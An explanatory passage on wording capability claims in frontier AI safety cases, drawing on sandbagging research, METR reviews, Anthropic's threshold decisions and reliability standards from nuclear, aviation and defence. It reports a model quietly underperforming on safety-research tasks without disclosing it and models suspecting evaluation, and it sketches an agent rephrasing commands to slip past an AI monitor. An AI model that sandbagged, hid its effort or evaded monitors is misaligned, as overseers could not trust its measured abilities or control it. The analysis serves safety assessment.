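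All these bounds apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. If a model fails three hundred times with a simple prompt, the formula gives an upper bound on its success rate with simple prompts, but not on its success rate with better tools.

### Better tools, later versions and models that hold back

How hard testers should try depends on the attacker they have in mind. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools such as a web browser, write software that lets it work as an agent, and fine-tune it. Testers should keep improving all of this until the model stops failing for silly reasons and further effort brings little gain. Even then, a government's hackers may do better, for example by fine-tuning the model on a private database of software flaws. Setting a low danger threshold helps because a model well below it can gain some ability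 from better tools and still be harmless.

Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence than failure after prompting, because training can bring out abilities that prompting didn't. It still isn't conclusive. Clymer and colleagues note that the training examples may be too few or too similar to one another, or that the model may be able to do the task by a method the examples don't show.

Later improvements can make a correct result out of date. Clymer and colleagues mention chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and which made existing models considerably more capable without changing their weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for such advances and withdraw the model if necessary. A result about one model also may not hold for the next. A safety case that cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's cyber range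 to support the claim that "OpenAI's models cannot break the range" would have been wrong once GPT-6 Astra existed.

A model may also do worse in tests than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging* when it is deliberate. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of it. A safety case can no longer rely on that judgment. In OpenAI's November 2026 study, GPT-6 Astra did less on work described as safety research and didn't mention this. Testers who had seen only the lower score would have underestimated the model, whatever the cause.

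Goemans and colleagues also thought sandbagging matters less in a safety case that covers only human misuse. OpenAI's result gives some reason to doubt this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and a test of hacking skill looks like harmful work. A model could underperform on the test and then put full effort into helping a criminal who describes the same job as routine maintenance.

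Repeating a test doesn't help if the model holds back every time or the test environment is broken. If a tester starts with a 20 percent chance that a model has some skill, and a 10 percent chance that a skilled model would hide it throughout the test, repeated failures can't lower the first estimate below about 2.4 percent. Lowering it further requires a different kind of evidence, such as results from fine-tuning. A model would find it hard to keep failing while training rewards it for copying successful examples, though Clymer and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced one might manage it.

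A model has to notice that it is being tested in order to hold back only in tests. AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Testers therefore can't assume that the model took the test for real use, though this finding isn't evidence that its suspicion changed its behavior.

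Testers can be mistaken about their own test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had told models in cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

### "Cannot rule out" as a reason for safeguards

After testing a model, a developer may conclude that it has a dangerous ability, that it lacks the ability, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Inconclusive results are increasingly common, and a safety policy has to specify what happens when they occur.

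When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it announced that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these include software that screens requests and answers, rewards for people who report ways around the screening, and measures against theft of the model's weights.

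OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability. It treated the model as High anyway and turned on the corresponding safeguards. Although Anthropic emphasized that it had not ruled out the capability and OpenAI that no one had demonstrated it, both had inconclusive evidence and acted as if the threshold had been crossed. Neither company withheld its model because of the uncertainty.

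This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, because needless safeguards usually cost far less than a disaster. However, "cannot rule out" has to mean more than "has a probability above zero". No finite number of tests brings a probability to zero, so on that reading every model would need the strictest safeguards. A developer needs to set a probability below which it counts a danger as ruled out, but neither company's announcement gave one. If extra safeguards cost £10 million and would prevent a disaster costing £100 billion, for example, they are worth having whenever the chance of that disaster is above one in 10,000.

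GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy matched each level of capability with safeguards, and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

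Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. It says that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic therefore asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and no longer ties each threshold to a numbered safety level.

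The thresholds remain, but some now allow for uncertainty. One applies as soon as it is "plausible" that AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, a developer's argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument has to draw on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the models tend to behave. Clymer and colleagues had predicted roughly this progression two years earlier.

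Arguments vary in strength, so the new approach fits the evidence better than a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed". But under the old policy, everyone knew what a developer had to do if it couldn't rule out that its model had crossed a threshold, whereas now somebody has to judge whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic thinks this should ideally be a third party with authority over all the leading developers, and admits that people may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. No such body exists yet, so for now the company decides, with outside experts reviewing its reports.

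### A survey of 16 staff

An inability argument needs tasks that the model fails, and one of those reviews shows that Anthropic was running out of them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, mainly because the model couldn't fully automate the work of AI researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that the model scored too near the top for them to be informative. METR had a similar problem with its own tests. It had expanded its set of tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded set as already nearly saturated.

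Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people did not at first choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

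The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who thought the chance was 40 percent and people who thought it was one in a million would both have had to choose it. METR therefore restates the result as 15 people putting the chance below 50 percent and one not answering. That result can't show that the risk is very low, just as 300 failures can't show "below 0.01 percent". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

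METR also objected that staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it in deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and that a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Another objection was that Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, which could bias the results, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also doubted that people are good at estimating how AI affects their own work.

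Two more objections concern the argument as a whole. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other kind of research, including weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. In the cyber template's terms, the report lacked the side-claim for a substitution. Second, the report ruled out only *full* automation. Progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous if AI systems ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction.

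METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field. METR had reasoned similarly in March about sabotage by the same model. METR (2026) called that risk "very low but not negligible" and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

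Evidence from public use also shows only that something hasn't happened, but in some ways it is better than evidence from a test. Users make far more attempts than testers can, with tools the testers never tried. If a model could replace a whole research team, somebody would probably have noticed, because that ability would be worth a great deal of money. Quiet sabotage would be much easier to miss. Evidence from public use also arrives only after release, so it can't support the initial decision to release the model.

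### Crossing a threshold by expectation

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research depended partly on how fast AI was improving. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

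Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR had access to an unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. If that estimate could easily be wrong by 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is nearly one half. When a report has to give a yes-or-no answer, the answer will be "not met", and the reader won't learn how close the decision was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

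The company's view changed within weeks, as its filings for a public share offering show. In the original registration statement, dated 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, acknowledged that this had already occurred and said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's public findings that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

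The second amendment followed on 10 November. In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic says it has determined that "we have met this threshold", based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed from current models. The company also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Reports that Anthropic had "met" its AI research threshold are therefore accurate, but they don't mean that any released model had reached it. On 9 November, the company had said in a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

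Acting on a forecast makes sense for this kind of danger, because the research behind test scores is already finished by the time they show that progress has sped up. A company that waited for the scores would always decide too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and the filing omits which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when.

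## How to word a claim of impossibility in a safety case

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and weapons use different wording to define when a designer may call an accident impossible.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects designers of new nuclear power plants to have "practically eliminated" accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it too soon for measures outside the plant to protect people. The agency's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) requires them to show that such an accident is "physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise". The IAEA prefers a proof of physical impossibility, but says that one is possible only in very specific cases. The laws of nature must exclude the accident, and the proof can't depend on operators or on equipment that has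 to switch on, such as a pump. A store with too little uranium for a chain reaction might qualify, but a store with enough for one would not, even if it had a reliable alarm.

Designers who argue that an accident is extremely unlikely may use probability calculations only to support an engineering analysis, and meeting a probability target doesn't excuse them from considering further reasonable precautions. The weakness of the IAEA's phrase "practically eliminated" is that it covers both accidents that are physically impossible and accidents estimated to be extremely unlikely, so a reader who sees only the phrase can't tell which is meant.

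The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires any aircraft failure that would kill several people to be "extremely improbable", rather than "impossible". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of one type. This means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, and dividing the goal among them gives one in a billion each.

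The FAA's wording and its number can be inconsistent. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour has about a 26 percent chance of happening at least once. The FAA treats the number as a guideline and generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, so a designer can't normally rely on one part being extraordinarily reliable.

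The US Department of Defense distinguishes improbable accidents from impossible ones. The 2012 text of *MIL-STD-882E*, which the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) updates, describes an "improbable" accident as "unlikely to occur, but possible", generally with a probability below one in a million. It reserves "eliminated" for cases where the hazard is no longer present and the accident cannot occur. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard from "improbable" to "eliminated".

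| Standard | Term for the impossible | Term for the very unlikely | Figure for the very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | "Practically eliminated" | "Practically eliminated" | None in the definition |
| FAA | None | "Extremely improbable" | About one in a billion per flight hour, or less |
| *MIL-STD-882E* | "Eliminated" | "Improbable" | Generally below one in a million |

AI developers would do well to copy the military distinction between improbable hazards and eliminated ones. A developer that adds a usage policy and a filter to a model with a dangerous skill may be able to argue that misuse is improbable, but the hazard remains because the model still has the skill.

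### The Space Shuttle

In his appendix to the commission's report on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

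Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. A first loss on that flight was nearly 800 times more probable under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'. Someone who had been 99 percent sure that the managers were right and 1 percent sure that the engineers were should then have become 89 percent sure of the engineers' estimate. NASA lost a second shuttle in 2003, bringing the total to two losses in 135 missions.

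Better evidence was available. Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25, and he thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 might be fair for mature designs. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A company can make the same mistake in a safety case by reporting the risk it has promised not to exceed as the risk that testers found.

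### Why tests cannot reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 explain why tests alone can't support figures this small. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered how long engineers would have to run a program to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 340 years even with 1,000 copies running side by side.

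Having separate teams write several versions of the program does not solve the problem, because their failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the versions fail independently. If they did, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had found that programs by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking for independence at the required precision would take as long as testing the whole system.

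Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts by treating all failure rates alike and then sees a program run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another *s* hours is

t / (t + s)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for at least as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving the next billion hours is about one in a million. An assessor who was nearly sure before the test that the program was reliable will still be nearly sure afterward, but mostly for reasons other than the test.

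The FAA accepts that engineers may be unable to test a complex system exhaustively, because nobody can list all the states it might enter, so it lets them rely partly on evidence about how they specified, designed and checked the system. This is sensible, though nobody has shown that any particular development process produces a failure rate of one in a billion.

### The probability that a component is perfect

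In a 2012 paper on systems with two safety channels, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a different quantity, the probability that a component is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail in its working life under stated conditions. An assessor can then assign a credence of, say, 0.99 to the claim "This component cannot fail".

Suppose an AI agent works on a company's computers, and two safeguards stand between it and the internet. Safeguard A is a second AI model that reads the agent's commands and misses one harmful command in 1,000. Safeguard B is a small program on a separate machine that passes traffic only to a fixed list of addresses. Engineers have proved that its code does this, but they give a probability of 1 in 100 to its not being perfect, perhaps because the proof left something out. A harmful command gets through only if both safeguards fail:

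P(A fails and B fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is not perfect)

= P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

= 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails. The second holds if A's chance of missing the command is the same whether or not B is perfect. That assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that two safeguards fail independently, because a command that is hard for A to judge may also be hard for B, but whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one command to the next.

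The calculation treats 1/1,000 and 1/100 as known. In practice the assessor is unsure of both, and one mistake could make both too low. For example, the engineers may have misunderstood which traffic is dangerous and then built and tested both safeguards on that basis. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C for such a shared mistake, in which case they assume the worst:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

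If C is 1 in 10,000, the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000. Nearly all of the new bound comes from the shared mistake, just as the logging bug came to dominate a long series of reports.

The figure for A also assumes that harmful commands aren't chosen to exploit A's weaknesses. An agent that wanted to get out could try many phrasings until one worked, so A's failure probability might be close to 1. The bound would then be close to 1 in 100, from B alone. A perfect B would not fail however cleverly the agent chose its commands, so a claim that B cannot fail is more useful against an opponent than a failure rate.

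It is also more useful over long periods. With 10,000 harmful commands, A is almost certain to miss at least one. If the chance of a shared mistake is negligible, the chance that any command ever gets past both safeguards is still at most 1 in 100. But only a simple component could plausibly be perfect. Nobody could reasonably be 99 percent sure that a large language model will never make a mistake.

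### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor who gives some probability to perfection must still spread the remaining probability over possible failure rates, and few people have opinions that precise. Researchers at City, University of London, including Littlewood and Strigini, developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

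The method can be turned round to assess an inability claim. Suppose a tester has a credence θ that a model will never succeed at some attack, and no opinion about its success rate if it sometimes does. The model then fails *n* independent attempts. If its success rate would otherwise be *p*, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(1 − θ) × p × (1 − p)^n / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − p)^n]

The worst case is the value of *p* that makes this largest. A high *p* would probably have produced a success already, and a very low *p* does little harm. The worst value is therefore in between, a little above 1/*n*. The table gives the results after 300 failures, with a separate worst case for the next 10,000 attempts.

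| Credence before testing that the model never succeeds | Worst-case chance that the next attempt succeeds | Worst-case chance of any success in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,100 | 46% |
| 90% | 1 in 7,600 | 9% |
| 99% | 1 in 81,000 | 0.9% |

The tests are good evidence about the next attempt but nearly useless as evidence about the next 10,000. In the second row, they lower the worst-case chance of a later success only from 10 percent to 9. Almost all the support for "never" has to come from the 90 percent confidence the tester started with, which depends on what they knew about the model before testing. A success rate of exactly zero is hard to believe for a model that picks its words partly at random, so some versions of the method use a rate below some tiny figure instead.

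### Confidence in AI safety cases

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield developed *Assurance 2.0*, a wider method for judging a whole safety case. Reviewers first check that each step of the argument follows, then weigh the evidence for its lowest-level claims. They also search for defeaters, and either answer them or record them as residual doubts whose risk somebody must assess and accept. They calculate a probability only after completing these steps.

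*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this to one small part of the inability template for cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim depends on seven components: three claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down, and four side-claims that connect them to each other and to the evidence.

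A developer can combine the components by adding up the doubt about each one. If the total must be no more than 5 percent and is split equally among the seven components, the developer must be about 99.3 percent confident in each. Multiplying the seven confidences gives almost the same requirement. With lower illustrative figures, including 60 percent for detection, multiplying gave 20 percent confidence in the whole claim, while adding the doubts gave zero.

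Barrett and colleagues say both methods assume that the components are independent, but only multiplication does. Adding the doubts doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one component is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. A developer who isn't sure how the components are related should therefore add the doubts.

Under both methods, stating a hidden assumption as a separate claim also adds a doubt and lowers the score, even though it improves the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections, which are subjective, and advise using such calculations mainly for less critical systems. Under the formula for flawed arguments, low confidence in a safety argument doesn't mean that disaster is likely.

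The lowest-level claims need probabilities, and the 60 percent for detection was only an assumption. Barrett and colleagues suggest getting estimates from a panel of language models over several rounds, a procedure based on the Delphi method for human experts. When they tried it on the template's defeaters, the panel estimated a 66 percent chance that test designers would choose biased tasks under pressure and a 19 percent chance that a model would evade fine-tuning by scheming. If the panel's figures for eight defeaters are accurate and the defeaters are independent, the chance that none of them holds is about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these defeaters.

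Ten runs of the panel gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, which is useful to an outside reviewer. It is much weaker evidence that the answers are right, because the runs used the same models and so share their blind spots. The panel was better calibrated than Metaculus on a selected set of questions, but those questions were not about defeaters in safety cases.

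Searching for defeaters seems more valuable than the final number. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the team, and then outside the company, try to break the argument. Their checklist includes *equivocation*, where "uplift" has a stricter meaning at the top of a safety case than in the claims below, and *circularity*, where the designers of a test assumed that AI lacks the ability they were testing for. Either mistake could lead a team to write "cannot" on the basis of a modest test result without anyone noticing.

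Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI mostly present a system as safe because its developer looked for problems at release and found none. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because engineers reduce risks throughout design and manufacture, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins et al. want safety cases to cover a model's whole life, from choosing its training data to withdrawing it from use. Otherwise a safety case may become "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers had already decided.

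In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years.

Feakins and colleagues are right that a clean test result is weak support for a safety case by itself. But nobody can yet calculate which skills a model will gain from a given set of training data, the way engine designers can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to stress. Evidence about design decisions will therefore be weaker for AI than for engines, so an AI safety case still needs the tests.

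### Rewriting one sentence

These methods can improve a sentence that might appear in any developer's report:

> The model cannot enable a cyberattack.

The first thing to fix is the subject, because "the model" could mean any version with any tools. Suppose the developer tested version 3.1 in its chat service with web search:

> Version 3.1, in our chat service with web search, cannot enable a cyberattack.

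The sentence also needs a person, a task and a period. Buhl and colleagues include the period in their sketch of a safety case. They leave room for a year of expected gains from better prompts and better software around the model, as well as for some further training. Once progress exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new safety case. Here the developer chooses a shorter period:

> Until 30 June 2027, version 3.1 in our chat service with web search cannot enable a person without security training to break into a small company's network within two weeks.

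The next problem is the word "cannot". The developer means that untrained people would not manage the break-in in practice, although nothing in logic, physics or the design prevents it. The evidence is a trial. Suppose 300 untrained people each spent two weeks attacking a copy of a small company's network, using the model with its refusals switched off, and none got in. By the rule of three, this gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on the share who would succeed. "Cannot" should therefore become "fewer than 1 in 100 could". Barrett and colleagues describe the same change, in which a developer replaces the claim that there is no risk with a limit on the risk, and can be more confident in the limit.

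The bound assumes that the trial resembles real use, and it isn't a credence. The developer should separately state its credence that the true share is above 1 percent and label it as a judgement. It should also list the reasons for that doubt (defeaters): real attackers might persist for longer, somebody might build better tools, or the model might have held back during the trial.

Finally, the developer has to say what would reopen the question, and the observation has to fit the claim. One successful novice would refute "cannot", but it would not refute "fewer than 1 in 100". Suppose the developer plans a second trial with 50 people. If the true share were 1 percent, three or more successes would have only a 1.4 percent chance. If it were 10 percent, they would have an 89 percent chance. Three successes would therefore be a good reason to withdraw the claim. The full version might read:

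> Fewer than 1 in 100 people without security training could use version 3.1, in our chat service with web search, to break into a small company's network within two weeks. This is a practical limit, and nothing in the model's design guarantees it. In a trial with refusals switched off, none of 300 people succeeded, which gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent. We judge there is a 10 percent chance that the true share is higher, because real attackers may persist longer or build better tools, and the model may have performed below its ability in the trial. This claim expires on 30 June 2027, or as soon as we change the model or its tools. We will withdraw it if three or more people succeed in our March trial of 50. The head of security accepts the remaining risk.

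The numbers are invented, but they show what the original sentence left out. If 20,000 untrained people tried such an attack, the bound would allow up to 200 successes. A board that read "cannot" might have released the model without safeguards, whereas the longer version would probably lead it to ask for safeguards or a larger trial.

Sometimes the evidence does support "cannot". A developer might write "The agent cannot send data out of this room, because its computer has no network hardware and nothing leaves the room without inspection." An inspector can check this reason. The developer should still state the probability that it is false, since developers can be wrong about such things, as Anthropic was about its simulated cybersecurity tests.

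### Objections to careful wording

One objection to hedged wording is that it lets a company avoid responsibility. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the company can point to the 10 percent and say it warned everybody. Vague hedges do allow this. For example, when Anthropic called its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 "uncertain", readers couldn't tell from that word how uncertain the company was or what would change its mind.

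A safety case that hedges a claim of impossibility should state how much doubt remains and who accepted it. Feakins and colleagues note that in established safety practice a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Someone who has signed for a 10 percent doubt can later be asked why that was acceptable, whereas someone who wrote "cannot" can say that all the evidence at the time pointed that way. Few executives will read a long list of qualifications, so the figure that matters most to the decision should come first.

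Another objection is that invented numbers mislead, as the shuttle managers' did. Goemans and colleagues left a numerical risk threshold out of their template for this reason, and Barrett and colleagues found credible figures hard to get. It helps to say where each number came from. In the rewritten claim, the 1 percent is calculated from a trial and the 10 percent is a judgement, so a reader can accept the first while doubting the second.

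If a developer has no basis for a number, it should say so, perhaps with separate figures for Belief and Plausibility. But using only words still expresses a judgement and makes it ambiguous, because "very unlikely" can mean 5 percent to one reader and one in a million to another. Very small figures deserve the most suspicion. A reviewer can ask, as Feynman did, how many years or attempts it would take to see one failure, and whether anyone has observed close to that many.

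Some hazards can be designed out, and engineers may also object that attaching a probability to them is pedantic. Elimination should come first. *MIL-STD-882E* puts it ahead of every way of reducing a hazard. If a company removes an agent's connection to a payment system, the agent can't make a payment through that route, and the missing connection supports that claim better than any test result could.

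A skill inside a model is much harder to remove than a connection. Feakins and colleagues give the example of knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They think that developers can't remove it completely, because the training data is so large, and that training a model to refuse requests for it works imperfectly. That leaves a risk for developers to reduce and accept.

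A chatbot without a network connection may still pose a cyberattack hazard. It can't attack a server directly, but it can write an attack program that a user copies and runs. A developer who wants to call the hazard "eliminated" has to show that the chatbot can't cause an attack through a user either.
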